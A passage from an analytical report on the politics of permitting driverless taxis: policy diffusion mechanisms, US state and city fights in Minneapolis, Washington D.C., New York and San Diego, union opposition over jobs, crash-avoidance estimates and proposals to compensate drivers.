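There is less evidence about recommendations from friends than Rogers's emphasis on them would suggest. Schwindt-Drews and colleagues note that people with no experience of automated cars may be especially open to other people's opinions. Wang and colleagues cite a 2020 Chinese study in which social influence and initial trust were the key determinants of whether people accepted automated vehicles. Both points are consistent with the study of Windows software, in which social pressure mattered only before people had used the software.

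The German experiment gives this a little support. Before and after their drive, participants rated social influence, roughly whether the people around them would want them to use the car. The average barely changed, from 4.74 to 4.62, while trust rose sharply. So the participants changed their own view of the car but didn't come to think their friends had changed theirs. The experiment covered only 30 people and one afternoon, so it can't support much more than that.

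People who have ridden in self-driving cars could spread a deployment's effect to friends who have not, but riders and their friends are concentrated among young, well-paid graduates in a few cities. Many retired people in small towns therefore have nobody to ask. If 7% of adults have ridden in a self-driving car and each adult had 20 close acquaintances chosen at random, about 77% of adults would know a rider. The real share is probably lower because riders tend to know each other. This would help explain how opinion could shift so quickly in San Francisco and so slowly elsewhere.

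A friend's pleasant ride is almost no evidence of how often driverless taxis injure people, so recommendations could start an information cascade in which a whole city trusts the cars because of a few good rides. Waymo's crash record supports that trust, but riders would probably have felt much the same about a service that was twice as dangerous.

Researchers could separate learning from imitation by copying the study of pineapple farmers in Ghana. They would test whether people book a driverless taxi because their friends' rides went well or only because their friends took one.

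## Where permission has spread and where it has stalled

By June 2026 Waymo was operating in ten American cities, but not in New York. *New York City has defeated Waymo* (Popa, 2026) attributes this to opposition from the mayor, the taxi lobby and the unions. New York's politicians had access to the same crash figures as everyone else, so evidence alone doesn't decide which governments allow driverless taxis.

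### Four reasons to copy another government

In *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, Shipan and Volden (2008) studied how 675 American cities adopted smoking restrictions between 1975 and 2000. They distinguished four reasons why one government might follow another, which lead to different predictions about driverless taxis.

| Mechanism | Why a government follows | What to expect after a success elsewhere |
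|---|---|---|
| Learning | It sees that the policy worked | Permission spreads to places where the evidence applies, and failures spread restrictions |
| Competition | It wants to win business, or avoid losing it to neighbours | Permission spreads among rivals for investment, perhaps before there are any safety results |
| Imitation | It wants to resemble a government it admires | Smaller cities quickly copy a big one, whatever the results |
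| Coercion | A higher government pays, pressures or overrules it | Permission comes from above, even if local people are unconvinced |

All four mechanisms affected the spread of smoking restrictions. When a restriction covered another 10% of a state's population, the odds that a given city there would adopt it rose by 49%. Cities were less likely to adopt restrictions if they might lose customers to neighbours that still allowed smoking. A city was about three times as likely to adopt a restriction if its nearest bigger neighbour had, but much of this apparent imitation was learning. After accounting for the other mechanisms, the neighbour's example raised the odds by only about 58%, and the effect faded within a couple of years.

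Preemption, in which a higher government's law overrides the rules of a lower one, had the largest effect. State laws that stopped cities from setting their own smoking rules cut the odds of a local restriction by 94%. The tobacco industry pursued such laws to fight cities with strict smoking rules.

The evidence that cities learn from each other's results is weaker than it looks. Shipan and Volden could not measure how well each city's restriction worked, so they counted how many people lived under such restrictions. That count cannot distinguish a council that studied the results from one that followed the majority. In a study of pineapple farmers in Ghana, researchers could distinguish learning from imitation because they knew each farmer's profits.

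### The American map

Twenty-six states allowed companies to offer driverless rides in July 2026, according to the list in IIHS's *Highly automated vehicles* (2026). Louisiana allowed only commercial vehicles such as trucks, and Virginia allowed only a pilot of roadwork vehicles. Eight more states and Washington, D.C., allowed only testing, and five of those states, including New York and Massachusetts, required a licensed driver in the car. The other 14 states had no specific law, which is not the same as a ban. Waymo has been testing in one of them, Minnesota, with people behind the wheel.

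Many of the permissive states never banned self-driving cars. Nevada passed the first law on them in 2011, and Texas, Georgia, Tennessee and North Carolina passed permissive laws in 2017. That was three years before Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Arizona, so the success of that service cannot have influenced their legislators. Competition for investment better explains these laws, and Arizona's governor was open about wanting the industry's business.

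Recent progress has been slow. A 2025 list prepared for Maryland's *SB 949* named 25 states with laws like the one the bill proposed. The IIHS list adds only Montana and New Hampshire, and counts Louisiana as a partial case. Stateline's *With more self-driving cars on the road, states put more rules* (2025) found that legislators in 25 states had introduced 67 bills on driverless vehicles that year, but only four states and Washington, D.C., had enacted any. In 2026, bills to expand the use of driverless vehicles stalled in at least eight states.

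Waymo's driverless mileage more than doubled between September 2025 and June 2026. If legislators had mainly been waiting for more evidence, more of them should have acted, although legislatures are slow and some meet only every other year.

Some of the clearest lessons have come from failures. Texas, which has barred its cities from regulating driverless cars since 2017, now requires companies to have a state licence and a plan for emergencies. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) links the new rules to robotaxis that had blocked emergency crews. ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026) mentions a Waymo car that tried to go the wrong way in a Houston carpool lane in March and another that drove into floodwater in April. The legislature passed the licensing law in 2025, so those two incidents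 can't have caused it.

### Congress and the federal regulators

Congress has never passed a general law on driverless cars. In 2017 the House approved a bill that would have stopped states from setting their own performance standards for the cars, but the Senate never voted on it. Congress had still not passed federal legislation by May 2026, despite the Trump administration's support for the industry, according to Bloomberg Government's *Push for Driverless Car Legalization Stalls in States Nationwide* (2026). In October, Aued complained in *Tuesday's Headlines Do the Robot* (2026) that cities and states were filling a void that the federal government should fill.

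Federal regulators have loosened some rules and started work on others. In July 2026 they cleared some robotaxis to operate without steering wheels, according to ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026). The same month, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the administration was developing requirements for how the cars behave on the road. Kevin Mullin, a congressman from the San Francisco area, introduced a bill to stop robotaxis from impeding emergency crews anywhere in the country, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026). San Francisco's fire department had complained about this since 2023.

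### China, Britain and Japan

The world's robotaxi fleet more than doubled in 2025, to about 8,000 cars in around 20 cities, according to the International Energy Agency's *Autonomous vehicles* (2026). Most of the commercial services were in China and the United States, and the rest were in Dubai and Abu Dhabi. Companies had begun testing in Europe, Japan and Korea.

China's national government lets chosen cities run trials within zones that local officials set. Shenzhen's rules for cars without drivers took effect in August 2022, and Baidu started charging for driverless rides in Wuhan and Chongqing that month. Other cities can learn from such trials, but the national government influences which cities hold them, so their spread does not depend only on persuading local officials.

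Britain and Japan both changed their laws before they had any robotaxi services. Japan has let operators apply to run driverless vehicles since April 2023, and the first to receive permission ran slow carts on a fixed route in the small town of Eiheiji. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In 2025 the government said it would allow small commercial pilots from spring 2026 and bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027. It predicted that the industry would create 38,000 jobs, which suggests that it was motivated by competition as well as by safety results abroad. The Act also lets local taxi licensing authorities veto driverless services that resemble taxis, a power that many American cities would like.

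### Minneapolis

The Minneapolis city council tried to add a restriction before any driverless service had started. In October 2026 it passed an ordinance requiring a human safety monitor in every driverless ride-hailing car. The monitor would need a driving licence and would earn at least the minimum wage, according to MPR News' *Waymo robotaxi regulation up for Minneapolis City Council vote* (2026).

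Supporters of the ordinance said that without it, thousands of ride-hailing drivers could lose their work. They added that it would give the city time to study the subject, because it would not take effect until October 2027. Critics of the cars also worried about safety, nuisance and privacy.

Minneapolis Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed the city council's autonomous rideshare rules. His spokesperson called them "a back door ban" that would tempt the state to overrule the city. On 15 October seven council members voted to override the veto, two fewer than needed, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026).

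A monitor can be a sensible precaution in a new service, and California also starts with a person at the wheel. But a monitor meant to protect jobs has to stay however well the car drives. Drivers account for more than half the cost of an ordinary taxi service, according to the IEA, so a permanent monitor would remove much of the reason for running a driverless service. Frey was probably right that the ordinance amounted to a ban, though some of its supporters might have welcomed one.

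It was not clear that Minneapolis had the power to pass such a rule. Minnesota's legislators had agreed that spring that the state needed its own rules, but could not agree about safety or the economic effects. In the same week as the failed override, the council in neighbouring St. Paul asked its planning commission to study the cars and suggest safeguards. St. Paul decided to gather information first, although a similar ordinance would be expected if cities imitated their nearest bigger neighbour.

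### Washington, D.C.

In May 2026 Charles Allen, a member of the D.C. council, introduced a bill to allow commercial driverless service. More than 80 people and organisations testified at a ten-hour hearing in July. In October Janeese Lewis George, then the presumptive next mayor, wrote that the city faced "a jobs crisis" and that rushing to legalise the cars would be irresponsible, according to Prince Of Petworth (2026), in *JLG*.

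Allen published a more cautious version in November. Greg Rogers (2026) reports in *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize* that it would limit each company to 200 cars and the whole city to 800. It would also let ride-hailing drivers bargain collectively and set a deadline for wheelchair-accessible cars. Rogers thinks paid service would be unlikely before 2028, even if the council passed the bill by the end of the year.

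A company's cars would have to cover 75,000 miles in Washington with no driver before it could apply for a commercial permit. That could show whether they can handle the city's streets, but it is too short a distance to show that they are safer than human drivers. At the human injury-crash rate Waymo uses as its benchmark, a fleet no safer than human drivers would have about a 75% chance of covering that distance without an injury crash.

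### New York

Governor Kathy Hochul proposed letting companies run limited driverless services outside New York City if they could show local support, according to Land Line's *New York tees up autonomous vehicle expansion as Texas races ahead*. She withdrew it in February 2026, according to *纽约叫停自动驾驶出租车扩张计划，Waymo 表示失望* (2026), IT之家's Chinese account of a TechCrunch story. Labour groups had opposed the change, citing job losses, road safety and local control.

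Uber and Waymo together spent more than $15 million lobbying state officials in the first half of 2026, according to *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year* (Jefferson, 2026). Much of that probably had nothing to do with robotaxis, since an Uber-backed group campaigning on insurance reported spending $12.7 million. In September, a new Waymo-backed group that includes several well-known New York political figures began campaigning on traffic safety, according to *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars* (Jefferson, 2026).

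In New York in July 2026, a Hunter College team led by former city traffic commissioner Sam Schwartz reported that Waymo's cars were less safe than the city's taxis and other for-hire vehicles. Waymo pointed out serious flaws, and the team retracted the report. The corrected version found that Waymo had 62% fewer injury crashes and 87% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, according to Nessen (2026), in *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report*.

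This comparison is useful because it measures Waymo against professional drivers instead of all drivers. As expected, the reduction in injury crashes was smaller than the 82% Waymo reports against ordinary traffic. But Waymo's record comes from other cities, so the two groups did not drive on the same streets.

Schwartz accepted the correction, conceding that "maybe it's not as bad as we made it sound", but said there were still problems. He had just co-written a novel in which terrorists hijack driverless cars and kill thousands of people. A good crash record can't rule out such an attack, because it would not appear in the data until it happened.

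### San Diego

In California the state decides whether driverless taxis may operate, so San Diego could not refuse them. The city's transit board filed a protest with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), asking it to delegate some control. The Star's *Robotaxis could see ‘public backlash’ amid job loss fears, study says* quotes Sean Elo-Rivera, the council member who chairs the board's taxi committee, as saying that the cars "literally replace people" and that "the only winners are rich people".

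The CPUC added San Diego to Waymo's paid service area in August 2026. The next month, the city council called for more safeguards after reports of driverless taxis obstructing emergency crews (Trevellyan, 2026, *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis*). If Waymo's service spreads there, its legal permission will be a case of coercion in Shipan and Volden's sense, regardless of what San Diegans come to think of the cars.

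| Place | Questions of fact | Who gains and who loses | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minneapolis | Safety, nuisance, privacy | Ride-hailing drivers' jobs | City or state |
| Washington, D.C. | How many jobs AI will displace | Workers already short of jobs | City council, subject to review by Congress |
| New York | Road safety, hijacking | Taxi and other driving jobs | State, with a say for local communities |
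| San Diego | Blocked emergency crews | Drivers' incomes, set against company profits | State, though the city wants a share |

Concerns about jobs appear in every row. The privacy objection is partly one of principle, but none of these opponents mainly argued that a driverless ride is wrong in itself. The demand for local control is a separate issue, because a city might want a say even over a car it trusted.

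### Jobs

Groups tied to the Teamsters, a union that represents many truck drivers, and to the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, blocked bills in New York, Virginia, Oregon, Maryland and at least four other states in 2026. A Teamsters spokesman told Bloomberg Government (*Driverless Car Legalization Push Stalls*, 2026) that the union would fight any bill unless it included "human operator requirements" and let communities set their own rules. Requiring a human operator rules out driverless taxis, so no safety record could win the union's support for them on those terms.

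The governor of Massachusetts faced the same pressure. The state's economic development bill was going to legalise driverless ride-hailing to help the state compete for investment, but the governor's office dropped the provision after labour leaders objected, including some from a new union representing more than 70,000 app drivers (Wilkins, 2026, *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*). Drivers in Massachusetts were better organised than those in most states.

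About 85% of Americans expect driverless cars to eliminate jobs, according to the Pew survey that researchers at UC San Diego analysed. Many people who like the cars presumably expect this too. The expectation becomes an objection when someone thinks the losses are unfair or that nobody will make up for them. More than 70% of the same respondents either thought the cars were a bad idea for society or were unsure.

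Pew asked these questions in 2021, when very few Americans had seen a driverless taxi, so working services did not create the fear, but they have made it more credible. In San Francisco, Waymo overtook Lyft in 2025 as the second most used ride-hailing service. Driverless trucks have followed a similar course. *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026) reports public wariness and even litigation as the trucks move from testing to commercial use.

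Most of drivers' losses are still to come. The world had about 8,000 robotaxis at the end of 2025, while more than 800,000 people in California alone drove for services like Uber and Lyft, many of them presumably part-time. Robotaxi rides also still cost more than ordinary ones in the United States and China. But drivers have good reason to organise now, because estimates of the 2035 fleet range from 700,000 to 3 million.

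### Lift operators

Supporters of driverless cars often compare them to lifts. They say people were once afraid to ride in a lift without an operator, and now nobody thinks about it.

Passengers have worked push-button lifts themselves since the 1890s, but the early ones could answer only one call at a time. That was adequate for a small block of flats but not for a busy office tower. Controls that could run a whole bank of lifts without operators arrived only around 1950, so part of the delay attributed to fear was due to engineering.

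A strike may also have encouraged the switch to automatic lifts. In September 1945 about 15,000 lift operators and other building workers in New York stopped work, disrupting business across the city. This gave landlords a reason besides wages to want automatic lifts. The better controls arrived within a few years of the strike, so it is hard to separate their effects, though popular accounts often treat the strike as the turning point.

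The comparison with lifts is also an odd way to reassure drivers. The economist James Bessen looked at 270 occupations in the 1950 American census and found that only one, lift operator, had since disappeared mainly because of automation. Lifts show that passengers can get used to a machine even when workers are right to fear losing their jobs to it.

Automatic lifts were politically easier to introduce because a landlord could usually install one without asking the public, and they did not put pedestrians at risk.

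### What delay costs

The strongest reply to the jobs objection is that people get hurt while governments wait. By Waymo's own benchmark, its cars have avoided about 55 crashes with serious injuries or deaths in 271.3 million miles, or roughly one for every 5 million miles.

Waymo's fleet drives about 50,000 miles per car each year, so the 800 cars in Washington's bill would cover about 40 million. If they did as well there as elsewhere, and every mile replaced a human-driven one, they would prevent about eight such crashes a year:

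$$40 \times \frac{55}{271.3} \approx 8$$

The real number would be lower if many passengers switched from the Metro. Waymo's record on deaths is still too short to estimate how many of the eight crashes would have been fatal. Even so, eight serious crashes a year is a lot for one city to accept for the sake of a slower process.

Politicians hear much less about the pedestrians robotaxis would have spared than about drivers who stand to lose their income. The drivers know they are at risk, but no one campaigns for the pedestrians because nobody knows which ones would have been spared.

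### Paying the drivers

A city could instead admit the cars and compensate the drivers. The public would get safer streets and, eventually, perhaps cheaper rides, while the drivers, a fairly small group, would bear most of the loss, so it seems fair for the public to pay them something. Compensation might also weaken opposition to the cars. But governments rarely compensate workers who lose their jobs to other machines, and it is hard to tell which part-time drivers have lost work to robotaxis and which would have left anyway.

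Washington's revised bill would charge companies 7.5 cents a mile and $750 a car. For the first three years, a quarter of the money left after administrative costs would go towards retraining displaced drivers. If 800 cars drove a total of 40 million miles a year, that share would be at most about $900,000 a year. The World Economic Forum puts the average cost of retraining a displaced worker at $24,000, according to The Star, so the money could retrain at most about 37 people a year.

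If each car replaced just one full-time driver, 800 people would need help, and the fund would help about 110 of them in three years. Retraining them all would cost about $19 million, or 16 cents for every mile the cars drove in that time. The original bill would have charged 15 cents a mile, though not all of that money would have gone to helping drivers. A fee of that size looks affordable once driverless taxis save most of a driver's pay, but less so while their rides cost more than ordinary ones.

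The bill would also retrain drivers for jobs in the driverless car industry. That industry can save on labour only if it employs fewer people than it replaces, so most drivers will need to look for work elsewhere, and many might prefer cash to retraining.

### Who would take the blame?

In *Governments, the Law and Robocars*, Brad Templeton advises governments to put off writing laws until they know what the cars are like. Templeton, the consultant who commented on San Francisco's politics, once advised Google's car project, which became Waymo. He points out that a law on test cars may require a human ready to take control, which also bans cars with no human aboard. Officials must later lift that ban, and Templeton thinks they will hesitate because people would blame them for any accident that followed, even one they had clearly not caused. Officials who leave the ban in place are unlikely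 to be blamed for the crashes that human drivers go on causing.

New York and Massachusetts both require a licensed driver in test cars, and both governors gave up on changing the law in 2026. The reported obstacle in both states was organised labour, not fear of blame for a crash. Mark Fagan, a transport consultant who teaches at Harvard, said that unions are "a pretty substantial voting bloc". The governors might have faced the same opposition even if the law had no rule about drivers.

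California is a counterexample. Its rules had required a person in every self-driving test car, but in February 2018 officials approved a change to allow empty ones. About three weeks later, a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona, and California officials still let the new rules take effect that April. If they had mainly been worried about blame, her death would have given them a good excuse to delay.

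The state lists offer a rough test of whether bans are especially hard to reverse. Maryland's 2025 list showed ten states and Washington, D.C., as allowing only testing. By July 2026, one of those eleven, New Hampshire, was on the IIHS list as allowing deployment. So was Montana, one of the 15 states on neither part of the Maryland list. This gives no sign that allowing deployment is harder where a restrictive law exists than where there is no law. But two changes in about a year are very little evidence, and the two lists may have classified New Hampshire differently.

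Templeton also warns against telling companies how to make a car safe. New Jersey is considering a bill that would require driverless cars to carry lidar, which measures distances with lasers, as well as cameras. That would exclude Tesla's robotaxis, which use only cameras (Popa, 2026, *New Jersey's robotaxi bill could ban Tesla over lidar*). Extra sensors may well be safer today, but if cameras alone later prove good enough, a legislator will have to propose removing a safety requirement, which Templeton thinks politicians avoid doing.

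His alternative also has a drawback. If governments write rules only after problems appear, other road users suffer the first problems, as Herzberg did under Arizona's very light rules.

Giving a rule an expiry date avoids some of the trouble on both sides. Arkansas requires a licensed driver in the car only for the first six months of a company's operation, and Kansas generally for the first twelve, so the requirement ends without a repeal. Washington's bill would treat an application as approved if the transport department missed its deadline to decide. But the bill's cap of 800 cars has no expiry date, and the council would have to vote again to raise it.
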